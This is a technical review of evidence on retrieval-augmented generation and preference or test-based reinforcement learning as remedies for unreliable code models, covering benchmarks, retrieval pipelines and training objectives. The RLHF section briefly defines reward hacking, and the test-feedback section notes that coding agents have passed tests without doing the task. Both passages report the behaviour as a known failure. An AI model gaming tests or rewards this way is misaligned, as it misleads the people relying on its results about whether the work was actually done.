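# Retrieval-augmented generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback as remedies for unreliable code models: what the evidence shows

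## How code models fail, and how retrieval and feedback training are meant to help

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs, usually from a description in English, a half-finished file, or both. Its developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text and source code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, described an early and influential example, OpenAI's Codex, which was trained on 159 gigabytes of Python files from the code-hosting site GitHub. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, note that next-token prediction puts statistical probability ahead of factual correctness. Nothing in this training checks whether a program runs, so the model produces code that looks like something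 a programmer might have written, with plausible structure and names, whether or not it works.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two frequently proposed remedies. In RAG, a search system finds relevant code or documentation and adds it to the prompt before the model answers, without changing the model. RLHF trains the model further to raise a score that stands in for human judgements of its outputs. A closely related method computes the score by running the program against tests instead of using human judgements. People often call both kinds of training "RLHF", although evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

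### Four meanings of "reliable"

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a code model for a function that looks up a customer by email address, using the company's own database library. The answer can fail in four largely unrelated ways.

The code a model writes can be wrong. A program is functionally correct if it does what the request asked. Chen and colleagues measured this by counting a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which are small checks that call the function with known inputs and compare the output with the expected one. A customer lookup fails if it returns the wrong customer or crashes when an address contains capital letters.

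A code model can be fragile, writing a working function when the prompt uses the word "customer" but a broken one when it uses "client". Robustness means giving equally good answers despite irrelevant changes, including reworded prompts and bad context such as an outdated file.

A code model can refer to things that do not exist, such as a package nobody has published or a method that a company's library never had. The program then fails at once, unless an attacker has since published a package under the made-up name.

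Generated code can also be insecure. A function that pastes an email address straight into a database command will pass every test that uses ordinary addresses, but it will also let a stranger read the whole customer table by typing a command in place of an address.

A remedy can reduce one kind of failure without affecting another. Putting a library's documentation in the prompt should keep the model from inventing methods, but if the documentation's examples paste strings into database commands, the model may well copy that vulnerability. Training on test results rewards whatever the tests check, so if no test includes a malicious string, the training provides no signal about security. A claim that a technique makes code models "more reliable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of failure the technique reduces.

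### Scoring programs by running them

Researchers used to score generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that a problem has a huge number of correct programs, most of which look nothing like the reference. They found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap. They instead proposed HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. On a single attempt, Codex had a 0.9 probability of solving an easy problem, adding one to every element of a list. Its probability fell to 0.17 when the problem was to sum the odd numbers in even positions.

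Because the same model writes a different program each time it samples, one attempt per problem gives a noisy score. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests for a problem. To estimate it, the evaluator samples n programs, with n at least as large as k, counts the number c that pass, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

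before averaging over problems. The denominator counts every possible handful of k programs out of the n. The numerator counts the handfuls that contain nothing but failures.

If 3 of 10 samples are correct, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 for k = 1, which is the success rate. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five samples contain only failures, so the formula gives 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Computing 1 − 0.7⁵ from the 30 percent success rate gives about 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler calculation is biased and comes out too low on average, because it treats a rate estimated from a few samples as exact.

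The two numbers in the example describe the same model. A pass@5 of 0.92 sounds dependable, but seven in ten of the model's programs fail, so a developer who asks once has a 0.30 chance of getting one that works. Codex showed the same gap on a larger scale, solving 28.8 percent of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with 100. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes an oracle that already has the tests and picks a sample that passes them. For a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, oracle selection from 100 samples solved 77.5 percent of the problems, while choosing the sample with the highest average probability per token solved only 44.5 percent.

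A second problem, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024), is that scores of this kind depend heavily on the quality of the unit tests. Seven or eight tests can miss many errors. Pass@k also measures only functional correctness, so the insecure customer lookup gets full marks.

### Inside a retrieval pipeline

The shop's database library shows why people use retrieval. It is private, so no public training set contains it. Tao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, add that most models learn from public repositories that have since gone out of date, so even a public library may have changed since the model was trained. Retrieval avoids both problems without retraining, but it involves several steps, and an error in any of them reaches the final program.

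The system first cuts source files into chunks, the units it can later fetch. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of ways to do this, covering 864 combinations of chunking method, search method, model and settings. Cutting along function boundaries did worst, although it is the intuitive choice and Google's guidance to practitioners recommends natural boundaries of this sort. On RepoEval, a benchmark in which models complete code inside real Python projects, whole-function chunks trailed every other method by 3.57 to 5.64 percentage points. Sliding windows, which cut a file into overlapping blocks of fixed size regardless of its structure, did best by a small margin. Wu and colleagues give two reasons why function chunks did badly. Functions are often short, so the chunks leave part of the available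 space unused, and they omit everything outside a function. In the shop's case, that could include the line at the top of the file that holds the name of the customer table. The lost material probably matters more than the unused space, because the gap remained at smaller prompt budgets, which function chunks do fill.

The next step is indexing, which stores the chunks in a searchable form but can lose the connections between them. *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026) argues that flat text chunks drop the information about which functions belong to a class and which files import which modules. The system it proposes indexes a repository as a tree of components, follows the calls between them to fetch the definitions a task needs, and adds ordinary text search. With it, a model of 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat one of 7 billion that used an existing retriever or none. This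 result is compatible with the good performance of sliding windows, despite some apparent tension, because the two studies differed in method and task. Wu and colleagues varied where the code was cut and tested short completions, while the tree index also records connections across the cuts and was tested on whole functions.

The system then builds a search query from the code around the cursor in code completion, or in a chat it may use the request itself. Either query can miss relevant code that uses different words. For example, a developer may ask to "look up a customer" when the library's method is called `fetch_account`. The ideal query would contain the words of the finished program, which does not exist yet, so a system called RepoCoder has the model write a draft and then searches again with that draft.

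The retriever ranks chunks by relevance to the query. BM25, a decades-old formula, scores each chunk by the words it shares with the query. Embedding methods use a neural network to turn each text into a vector and compare the vectors' directions, so they can match "customer" with "account". BM25 misses synonyms, while embedding methods can rank code that resembles the query above the definition that the task requires. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the choice of retriever changed RepoEval scores by at most 1.11 points, and BM25, which needs no training, performed comparably to three neural retrievers. On CrossCodeEval, a second benchmark, the neural retrievers usually scored higher, but by at most 2.18 points. Tao and colleagues list other options, including exact matching of identifiers, search over graphs of the code, and combinations of all these methods.

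Last, the system inserts the top-ranked chunks into the prompt, up to some limit. A tight limit can exclude the one chunk that matters, while a loose one lets in irrelevant code, and Tao and colleagues report that weaker models suffer from context overload. Wu and colleagues found that more context mostly helped. Increasing the retrieved code from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens raised scores by up to 4.2 points, with most of the gain reached by 4,096. Some of the largest prompts did slightly worse on CrossCodeEval, which they interpret as a sign of noise. All their models had between 6 and 9 billion parameters, so the limits could differ for much larger ones. Even when the prompt contains the right definition, the model can still write a call that contradicts it.

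Despite these weaknesses, retrieval in this study beat no retrieval by a wide margin. The average exact-match score on CrossCodeEval rose from 9.14 percent to between 24 and 28 percent, depending on the chunking. A completion counts only if it reproduces the original code character for character, apart from spacing, so a correct line written differently scores zero. Nobody ran the programs. The scores are good evidence that retrieved code helps a model continue a project in a way that fits its existing code, but weaker evidence that the resulting software works.

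### Training on human judgements

RLHF was developed for the many tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. The recipe starts with a language model already trained on roughly ten thousand examples to answer requests instead of just continuing text.

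A reviewer then sees a prompt and two answers, such as two versions of the customer lookup, and picks the better one. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts at this stage.

A training run needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers train a reward model to predict them. This is usually a copy of the language model with an added output that produces a single number r for any prompt and answer. The standard assumption, which goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

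$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Training uses these choices but not the reasons for them, so if reviewers like tidy code with confident comments, the reward model learns to give such code higher scores.

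In the final stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert writes the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where π is the model in training, x a prompt, y an answer, and π_ref a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. The second term is a penalty that grows as the two drift apart, and β sets its strength. It has to be there because the reward model is only a proxy. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe what can happen otherwise: the model degenerates into incoherent text that exploits flaws in the reward function. That is an extreme case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted.

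Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, is a shortcut through all this. It uses the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers and aims at the same penalised goal, but it skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

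with y_c the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one, and σ the same S-shaped function as in the preference formula. Each fraction measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer relative to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. A curious side effect is that both probabilities can drop, as long as the rejected answer drops further, and it is not obvious where the lost probability goes. Lambert judges DPO a hair behind full reinforcement learning in quality and much easier to run, one plausible reason for the gap being that its pairs often come from older or different models.

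### Letting the tests decide

A machine can check a program by running it, which it can't do with an essay. Lambert's example is a request for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The checker runs the model's program and tests whether it returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1, and 55 for n = 10. The reward is 1 if all three are right and 0 otherwise, though some set-ups give partial credit. The rest of the training loop is much like RLHF, with the test run replacing the reward model. Lambert and collaborators named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024, but researchers had already used the results of running code as a training signal.

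Much of what has been called "RLHF for code" since 2022 is training of this second kind, because tests have practical advantages over human comparisons. Human comparisons are expensive, and Lambert puts the data budget that open research groups could not afford at $100,000 to $1 million. Running a test takes a moment of computer time. A test also accepts any program that behaves correctly, whatever its style, and gives the same result every time, which matters when a training run may repeat the same problems hundreds of times. The reward is also very nearly the quantity that benchmarks such as HumanEval report, so success in training shows up directly in the published score. This overlap calls for some caution, since a weakness in the tests can inflate both the training reward and the benchmark score.

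Human feedback and test feedback fail in different ways. A human judge can assess readability, or notice that a program answers the wrong question, but may approve code that only looks right. A test suite isn't swayed by how code looks, but it can't catch errors in behaviour it doesn't exercise. Lambert reports that many teams drop the drift penalty when they train on checkable rewards, because such rewards are less prone to over-optimisation than a learned reward model. Even so, coding agents have found ways to pass tests without doing the task. A jump in pass@1 after training on tests also doesn't show what the model would have learned from human reviewers, nor does a reviewer's preference for a model show that its programs run.

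### What each remedy could fix

Retrieval rests on the hypothesis that the model fails because it lacks a piece of knowledge, and that supplying that knowledge when the model writes code will fix the failure. If so, retrieval should help most with private code, new releases and obscure libraries. It should help less where the model has already learned the material, and Tao and colleagues note that strong models may have memorised common libraries.

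Feedback training, by contrast, assumes that the model can produce the right program but does so too rarely. Lambert calls a version of this the elicitation view, in which training after the initial phase amplifies valuable behaviour already in the base model. If this view is right, feedback training should raise pass@1 towards the model's earlier pass@100. Lambert thinks the view fits light training recipes better than the compute-heavy ones used for frontier models.

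The way test-based training works partly supports using retrieval for missing knowledge and training for recurring mistakes. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all earn zero reward, and the algorithm can't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. A model that has never seen the name `fetch_account` could therefore keep failing for the whole run, while one line of documentation in the prompt would supply the name. If a model often fails to handle a missing customer, rewards for passing the relevant test can make that mistake less frequent, without a document about missing customers.

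Both remedies now apply to far stronger models than the 2021 Codex. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that the best success rates on HumanEval exceed 95 percent, but it lists correctness, security and awareness of large codebases among the gaps between benchmarks and real use. In the 2026 edition of their survey, Tao and colleagues say that agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's current Codex work effectively in large codebases with many dependencies between files. Lambert, writing in November 2026, counts coding agents as a key commercial success of reasoning models trained with checkable rewards.

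## Retrieval tested across basic, library and repository tasks

If retrieval works by supplying knowledge that a model lacks, it should help a great deal on some programming tasks and hardly at all on others. *CODERAG-BENCH* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024) was an early and unusually broad test of this idea. It ran ten retrievers and ten language models on eight existing Python datasets, with a pool of 25 million documents to retrieve from. The strongest of those models was GPT-4o, so the absolute scores are out of date. The differences between kinds of task are still useful, because most later studies examine only one kind.

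### What CodeRAG-Bench compares

Three of the datasets contain basic exercises that need little beyond Python itself: HumanEval, the larger but similar MBPP, and LiveCodeBench, whose 400 contest problems are newer than the models' training data. Two others require libraries. DS-1000 has 1,000 data-science problems built on seven common libraries, such as pandas (a toolkit for tables of data), and ODEX has 945 problems spread over 79 libraries. Two more involve whole projects. In RepoEval, the model must write 373 functions missing from real repositories, and in SWE-bench Lite, it must edit project files to repair 300 faults reported on GitHub. The eighth dataset tests only search.

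The documents come from five sources: about 1,100 worked solutions to the basic exercises, 79,400 tutorial pages, 34,000 entries of library documentation, 23.5 million posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and 1.7 million GitHub files. For the repository tasks, the retriever searches the project's own code.

Each model worked under up to three conditions: with the problem alone, with the problem and the five documents that a retriever ranked highest, and with the problem and its gold documents, which the researchers had marked as containing what the task needs. Gold documents stand in for a perfect retriever, but how much of the answer they reveal varies a lot. For HumanEval and MBPP, the gold document is the exercise together with its solution. For the library tasks, it is the manual entry for each function that the reference solution calls, usually one or two entries.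 For SWE-bench Lite, it is the set of files that the real repair changed, so the model knows where to work but not what to write. For RepoEval, it is a 20-line snippet of the missing function. The snippet probably doesn't contain the whole answer in most cases, since no model passed even half of RepoEval with gold snippets, while four passed over 90 percent of HumanEval when given the solution.

### Large gains inside repositories, losses on familiar libraries

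The table gives the percentage of problems solved by GPT-3.5-turbo, or by GPT-4o for SWE-bench Lite, which was too hard for the weaker models. The "retrieved" column shows the worst and best results across five retrieval set-ups.

| Dataset | No retrieval | Retrieved | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 72.6 | 64.0–75.0 | 91.5 |
| MBPP | 70.8 | 66.8–72.6 | 72.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.3 | 33.5–35.8 | – |
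| DS-1000 | 43.7 | 36.7–37.4 | 42.9 |
| ODEX | 41.7 | 36.2–41.0 | 40.3 |
| RepoEval | 23.9 | 30.8–49.6 | 39.1 |
| SWE-bench Lite (GPT-4o) | 2.3 | 6.7–21.7 | 30.7 |

Nearly all the benefit is in the two repository datasets. GPT-3.5-turbo at best doubled its RepoEval score, and the two open models in the same experiment gained slightly more. GPT-4o repaired 7 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite faults without retrieval, 65 with retrieved files and 92 with the gold files. These figures come from the paper's tables, and its text gives slightly different gains in places. The low starting points explain much of the improvement. Without retrieval, GPT-4o had only a description of the fault and could not see the project, so access to the right files was bound to help. Later coding agents open those files themselves.

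On DS-1000, by contrast, GPT-3.5-turbo lost 6 to 7 points whichever retriever it used. Even the right documentation did not help: the model scored 42.9 with gold entries and 43.7 without. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong models had already memorised common libraries such as pandas. The retrievers also seldom found the right entries. On NDCG@10, a search score that reaches 100 when the right documents head the list and falls as they slip down the first ten places, BM25 scored 5.2 and the best of the ten retrievers scored 33.1. The retrieved documentation therefore mostly described functions the model did not need, and the gap of five or six points between the gold and retrieved conditions is a rough estimate of how much this lowered its score.

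An example from ODEX shows how retrieval can do damage. The task was to find the values that two pandas series, `s1` and `s2`, have in common. The retriever returned the manual entry for `join_segmentations(s1, s2)`, which combines image segmentations but has arguments with the same names, and the model then called that function.

Retrieval barely changed scores on LiveCodeBench. The retriever could draw only on solutions to HumanEval and MBPP exercises, which are much easier than LiveCodeBench's contest problems.

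More surprisingly, retrieved snippets beat gold ones by ten points on RepoEval, although the gold snippets were supposed to show the best a retriever could do. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra context, and a comparison of retrievers supports them. BM25 and OpenAI's embedding model were equally good at finding the gold snippets, with NDCG scores of 93.2 and 93.0, yet GPT-3.5-turbo solved 30.8 percent of the tasks with BM25's five snippets and 48.0 percent with OpenAI's. With the gold snippet alone, it solved 39.1 percent. Both five-snippet prompts must usually have contained the gold snippet, so the other snippets seem to have hurt with BM25 and helped with OpenAI's model. A neighbouring function that shows how the project names its variables may be as useful as the gold snippet, but annotating a single right answer misses this. Wu and colleagues, who compared completions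 with the original text instead of running them, found almost no difference between retrievers on RepoEval. Running the programs may reveal differences that text matching hides, although the two studies also used different models and chunks.

Some gains from retrieval have little to do with knowledge. StarCoder2-7B, the weakest of the three models in the retrieval experiment, solved over 50 percent of MBPP with retrieved examples that did not include the answer, but only 34.8 percent with the answer itself. The paper's two tables disagree on its score without retrieval, giving 10.4 and 2.4 percent, both suspiciously low for such easy exercises. Most likely, the bare prompt, which had no instructions or sample answers, did not make clear what form the output should take, and any worked example would have done so.

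A study of a related task makes this more plausible. In *When More Retrieval Hurts*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models write code-review comments, with past comments as examples, and measured how closely the wording matched human reviewers' comments. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.84 without an example, 11.29 with a random one and 12.32 with the best match, so most of the gain came from having any example at all.

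### Answers in the corpus, and a subset of 29 problems

Some very high HumanEval scores in CodeRAG-Bench are weak evidence about the value of retrieval. In the experiment behind the table above, the researchers removed the answers to HumanEval and MBPP from the pool of solutions before searching it. In a second experiment, which made all five sources available, the models could apparently retrieve the answers. StarCoder2 rose from 31.7 to 97.6 percent with worked solutions, a jump consistent with copying. GPT-4o rose from 75.6 to 94.5 percent with the same source and to 91.5 percent with Stack Overflow posts. Wang and colleagues read the retrieved posts and tutorials and found that many discussed the same problem as the exercise and included code. With the answers removed from the pool, GPT-3.5-turbo's best HumanEval score was 75.0 percent, only 2.4 points above its score without retrieval.

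Leakage does not explain all of the gains from retrieval. GPT-4o also reached 90.9 percent on HumanEval with library documentation, although the exercises hardly use libraries. The baseline in CodeRAG-Bench may be too low. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (Seddik, Seddik and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.4 percent for GPT-4o on HumanEval without retrieval, nearly 13 points higher than in CodeRAG-Bench. Prompts and model versions may account for the difference, but the 15-point gain from documentation could shrink to 2 or 3 points with a stronger baseline.

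ODEX-hard, the paper's best-known evidence that retrieval helps with rare libraries, has a different problem, which is its small size. The subset is drawn from problems that use the 20 least common libraries in ODEX. Every score on it is a multiple of 1/29, which implies that it has 29 problems. The researchers report that documentation found by most retrievers improved results by 20.3 to 40.1 percent, but these are relative improvements on very small numbers. When GPT-3.5-turbo rises from 17.2 to 24.1 percent, it has solved seven problems instead of five. With another retriever, it solved four.

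With gold documentation, eight of the ten models improved on ODEX-hard and two stayed the same, whereas four of the ten got worse on the full ODEX set. But all ten models were tested on the same 29 hard problems, so a few problems with unusually helpful manual pages could explain the whole pattern. Studies designed around unfamiliar libraries are a much better basis for the claim.

### Tasks fixed and tasks broken

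An average gain of zero can mean that retrieval did nothing, or that it fixed ten tasks and broke ten others. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use retrieval, and more recent work shows some of these gains and losses on individual tasks.

Seddik and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by retrieving smaller pieces of code. They extracted 115,000 Python functions from a public collection of questions and answers, then split each function into its nested blocks, such as a loop or the two branches of an `if` statement. This produced a graph of about 425,000 nodes, which they call a programming knowledge graph. For each request, the system finds the block closest in meaning, prunes the inner branch whose removal brings the rest closest to the request, and adds what remains to the prompt. The added code averages about 85 tokens, compared with over 200 for BM25.

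On average, retrieving small blocks of code worked better than retrieving from the unprocessed collection or not retrieving at all. Across five open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the average HumanEval score was 49.0 percent without retrieval, 34.8 with BM25 on the unprocessed collection and 55.0 with blocks. The corresponding MBPP scores were 45.4, 35.2 and 48.2. One model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, still did worse with blocks on both benchmarks, falling from 70 to 68 percent on HumanEval and from 56 to 47 on MBPP. Block retrieval also changed the kinds of errors models made. CodeLlama-7B's undefined-name errors on MBPP dropped from 138 to 65, but StarCoder2-7B, which had made no indentation errors, made 18 when it had retrieved blocks to imitate.

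The study recommends counting the tasks that retrieval helps and hurts, and for two of the open models it shows how far the HumanEval problems solved with and without retrieval overlap. CodeLlama-7B solved 16 problems only with block retrieval, 12 only with BM25 search over whole functions, and 27 in all three settings (block retrieval, BM25 and no retrieval). For Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, the overlap can be partly inferred from the published scores. It solved 158 of the 164 problems unaided and 155 or 156 with each form of retrieval. An oracle that picked the best answer to each problem from all the runs would have scored 100 percent, so each of the six problems the model failed unaided was solved in at least one retrieval run. But in every retrieval run, the model failed more problems it had solved unaided than it newly solved.

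This is a good argument for generating several answers and choosing among them. The system's reranker discards programs that crash, then picks the one most similar to the request. It raised the open models' averages to 59.8 percent on HumanEval and 60.6 percent on MBPP. The comparison favors retrieval, though, because the reranker chooses among up to six programs while the baseline without retrieval gets one attempt. Choosing among six attempts made without retrieval might have done nearly as well, but the paper didn't test this. Seddik and colleagues call for future comparisons with equal compute.

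Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, counted broken tasks directly. They used three sets of library problems (DS-1000, CoNaLa and Pandas-Numpy-Eval) and a corpus of 70,956 documentation entries. They controlled retrieval recall, the share of the gold documents that reach the prompt, by starting with all the gold documents and replacing them step by step with plausible but useless ones.

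Retrieval improved results only when recall was high. On DS-1000, CodeLlama-13B needed 80 percent recall to beat its score without retrieval, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini needed 100 percent. On the other two datasets, the threshold ranged from 60 to 100 percent, except that CodeLlama on Pandas-Numpy-Eval did not benefit at any recall level. These thresholds help explain the DS-1000 losses in CodeRAG-Bench, where even the best retriever missed much of the relevant material.

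Even with every gold document in the prompt, models failed some tasks that they had solved unaided. These failures made up between 3.0 and 12.6 percent of all tasks. The samples are modest (the percentages fit sets of 84, 157 and 167 tasks), so the worst case is about 21 tasks. In one failure, the task was to compute the date seven days ago. The model received the correct entries for `now` and `timedelta` and used both, but did not import the module that contains them. Without the documentation, it had written the import line and solved the task. The entries seem to have made the model focus on using the listed functions rather than writing a complete program.

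### How many documents to add

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of retrieved documents, from 1 up to 20 for code and up to 40 for question answering. Five to ten documents reliably worked best for ordinary question answering, but they found no such optimum for code. GPT-4o-mini, for example, did best with one document on DS-1000 and with sixteen on Pandas-Numpy-Eval. Adding documents also made models fail tasks they had solved with just one. These failures made up between 2.4 and 19.0 percent of all tasks, depending on the model, dataset and number of documents, and the share did not rise steadily as documents were added.

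Other studies differ on how many documents or examples work best. Five documents worked best in most CodeRAG-Bench settings. *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* (2026), a comparison of pipeline components, reports that code generation often peaks at three. *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), which studies a language for blockchain contracts, found that two examples were enough for the newer Qwen2.5, while the older CodeLlama benefited from a third. For review comments, Meng and colleagues found that one example worked better than three, and three usually worked better than five.

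The quality of the lower-ranked results probably explains part of this. Zhao and colleagues found the steadiest gains on Pandas-Numpy-Eval, where the retriever's recall was highest, and erratic results on the two datasets where it was lower. It would also explain why Wu and colleagues, who retrieved from the project being completed, found that more context mostly helped. A fifth snippet from the same project is likely to be relevant to the task, whereas a fifth manual entry usually describes a function the program doesn't need. Length can also do harm. When the CodeRAG-Bench researchers put whole GitHub files into HumanEval prompts, only 3.7 percent of the programs passed, compared with 30.5 percent when they used just the opening chunk of each file.

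### Retrieving only when the model is unsure

If retrieval breaks tasks that a model can already solve, the obvious remedy is to skip retrieval for those tasks. In *SRACG*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a system that tries to identify them before retrieving anything.

For each task, the model writes 100 candidate programs and a set of test cases, and the system runs every program on every test. It then groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass. The highest product is the confidence score. If the highest-scoring group has 80 programs that pass 50 tests, the score is 4,000, and the model can probably solve the task without retrieval. If that group has 10 programs that pass 12 tests, the score is 120. The system uses retrieval only for the third of tasks with the lowest scores.

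For those tasks, the system picks a single example that resembles both the request and the code the model tends to write, on the theory that an unfamiliar style confuses the model. The prompt also includes a step-by-step explanation of the example to discourage blind copying.

The results on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, are the clearest evidence here for being selective:

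| Method | GPT-3.5-turbo, pass@1 | DeepSeek-V3, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 59.82 | 82.80 |
| Best match added to every task | 56.21 | 80.22 |
| SRACG without the selection step | 62.37 | 82.11 |
| SRACG | 66.88 | 85.97 |

Adding the best match to every task lowered both models' scores by 2.6 to 3.6 points. Choosing examples more carefully recovered most of that loss, but DeepSeek-V3 still scored slightly lower than it did without retrieval. Both models beat their no-retrieval scores only with selection.

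Wang, Ma and colleagues also report results for individual tasks. Of the 54 tasks that the system flagged for GPT-3.5-turbo, retrieval fixed 25 and broke 3, while 18 stayed right and 8 stayed wrong. For Qwen-Turbo, it fixed 17 and broke 2. In the Claude Sonnet 4 results, by contrast, retrieval broke more tasks than it fixed. The number of fixed tasks somewhat overstates the improvement, because a task counts as correct only if its pass@1 is 1.0. A task therefore counts as "fixed" if 70 of 100 programs passed before retrieval and all 100 passed after it.

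The method takes a lot of computation, since it generates and runs 100 programs before deciding whether to search. CodeT, an earlier method, is a fairer comparison than plain generation because it also samples many programs and tests, but it picks the best program by agreement, without retrieval. CodeT reached 62.14 and 83.25 percent, so retrieval and its refinements add perhaps 3 to 5 points beyond the gain from running the samples. The cut-off of one third worked best on these same benchmarks, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

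Confidence signals that take less computation are not yet reliable. *Beyond "What to Retrieve"* (2026) used a model's uncertainty to control retrieval and repair, and measured how well that uncertainty predicted failure. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a Gemini model scored 0.905 and a GPT model scored 0.167, meaning the GPT model tended to be more uncertain about the tasks it got right. The test had only ten tasks, so neither score is precise, but a rule tuned on one model could clearly fail on another. With the full system, the GPT model solved eight tasks instead of one, mostly because the system checked candidate programs and chose among them.

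### Do stronger models gain less?

On HumanEval, a set of general exercises, the closed models that Seddik and colleagues tested averaged 86.6 percent without retrieval and 83.8 percent with retrieved blocks, although the same blocks added six points for the open models. Models scoring that high have little left to gain. If a system already solves 158 of the 164 problems, retrieval can cause errors on many more problems than it can fix. CodeRAG-Bench shows a similar pattern on DS-1000, where retrieved documentation raised StarCoder2 from 29.2 to about 36 percent but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo to about 37 percent.

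The pattern does not hold for repository tasks. GPT-4o rose from 32.4 to 62.2 percent on RepoEval, a gain of 29.8 points and slightly more than any of the weaker models in the retrieval experiment. A model also needs a certain level of ability to make use of the right file. On SWE-bench Lite, none of the eight models below GPT-3.5-turbo solved more than two of the 300 problems, even with the gold files in the prompt.

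The pattern isn't uniform outside repositories either. *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* reports gains for every model it tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o on APPS, a set of programming problems. On MBPP+, SRACG improved DeepSeek-V3 the most, though it was the strongest of the seven models tested. Zhao and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's strength and the recall it needed on code tasks.

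The benefit of retrieval seems to depend more on what the model already knows than on how strong it is. *MatClaw* (2026), which describes an agent for materials science, tested five models on 300 questions about code for pymatgen, a specialist library. Retrieval raised every model's score by 8.7 to 13.4 points. The newest models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, answered 86 and 90 percent correctly from memory and 98 to 99 percent with retrieval. Older models with retrieval reached 96 to 97 percent, beating the newer ones without it. This shows that newer models still lack some knowledge of the library, but because answering questions is easier than writing working programs, it doesn't show how many more of their programs would run with retrieval. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) found no significant benefit from retrieval, for GPT-5 or any other model tested, when the prompt already included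 full documentation of the code to be written.

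## Retrieval for unseen classes from real projects

That finding comes from *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, a broader test of retrieval on new code, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026. Three researchers at Concordia University asked seven models to write whole classes from real projects. A class groups data with the functions that work on it, called methods. Writing a class is harder than writing a single function because all its methods have to be consistent with how it stores its data.

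The benchmark, RealClassEval, has 400 Python classes from GitHub. Half come from projects created after March 31, 2025, later than the models' training data, and the other half from CodeSearchNet, an older public collection that the models had probably seen. The researchers tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Codestral and Qwen 2.5 Coder. Each model received the skeleton of a class, meaning its name and the names and arguments of its methods, with full documentation, no documentation, or a partial version from which the researchers had randomly removed about 40 percent of the text. It received nothing else from the project.

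The retrieval runs used only the new classes as tasks, and each prompt also contained two complete older classes. An embedding model chose the two whose skeletons most resembled the target, from only 200 CodeSearchNet classes. A much larger pool was probably available. *OpenClassGen* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) describes a collection of 324,843 classes from 2,970 projects, which is also the number of older projects that passed RealClassEval's filters. With so few candidates, the closest match may not be very close, so the experiment tests a weak form of retrieval that uses loosely similar examples from unrelated projects.

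The tool Pynguin generated the tests from the original classes. A model's score on a class is the share of tests that its version passes, so a version that passes three out of four tests scores 75 percent, whereas it would score zero under pass@1.

### Small gains, and none for GPT-5

| Documentation | Mean gain from retrieval (points) | Scores improved | Scores worsened | Models with a significant gain | GPT-5's change |
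|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.55 | 81 | 51 | 0 of 7 | −0.8 |
| Partial | 4.25 | 125 | 55 | 5 of 7 | −0.6 |
| None | 3.58 | 141 | 77 | 0 of 7 | +1.1 |

Retrieval improved 347 scores and worsened 183 out of up to 4,200 comparisons (200 classes, seven models and three levels of documentation), so most scores did not change. The average change was positive in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and documentation level. A small real benefit is therefore likely, although all 21 averages come from the same 200 classes.

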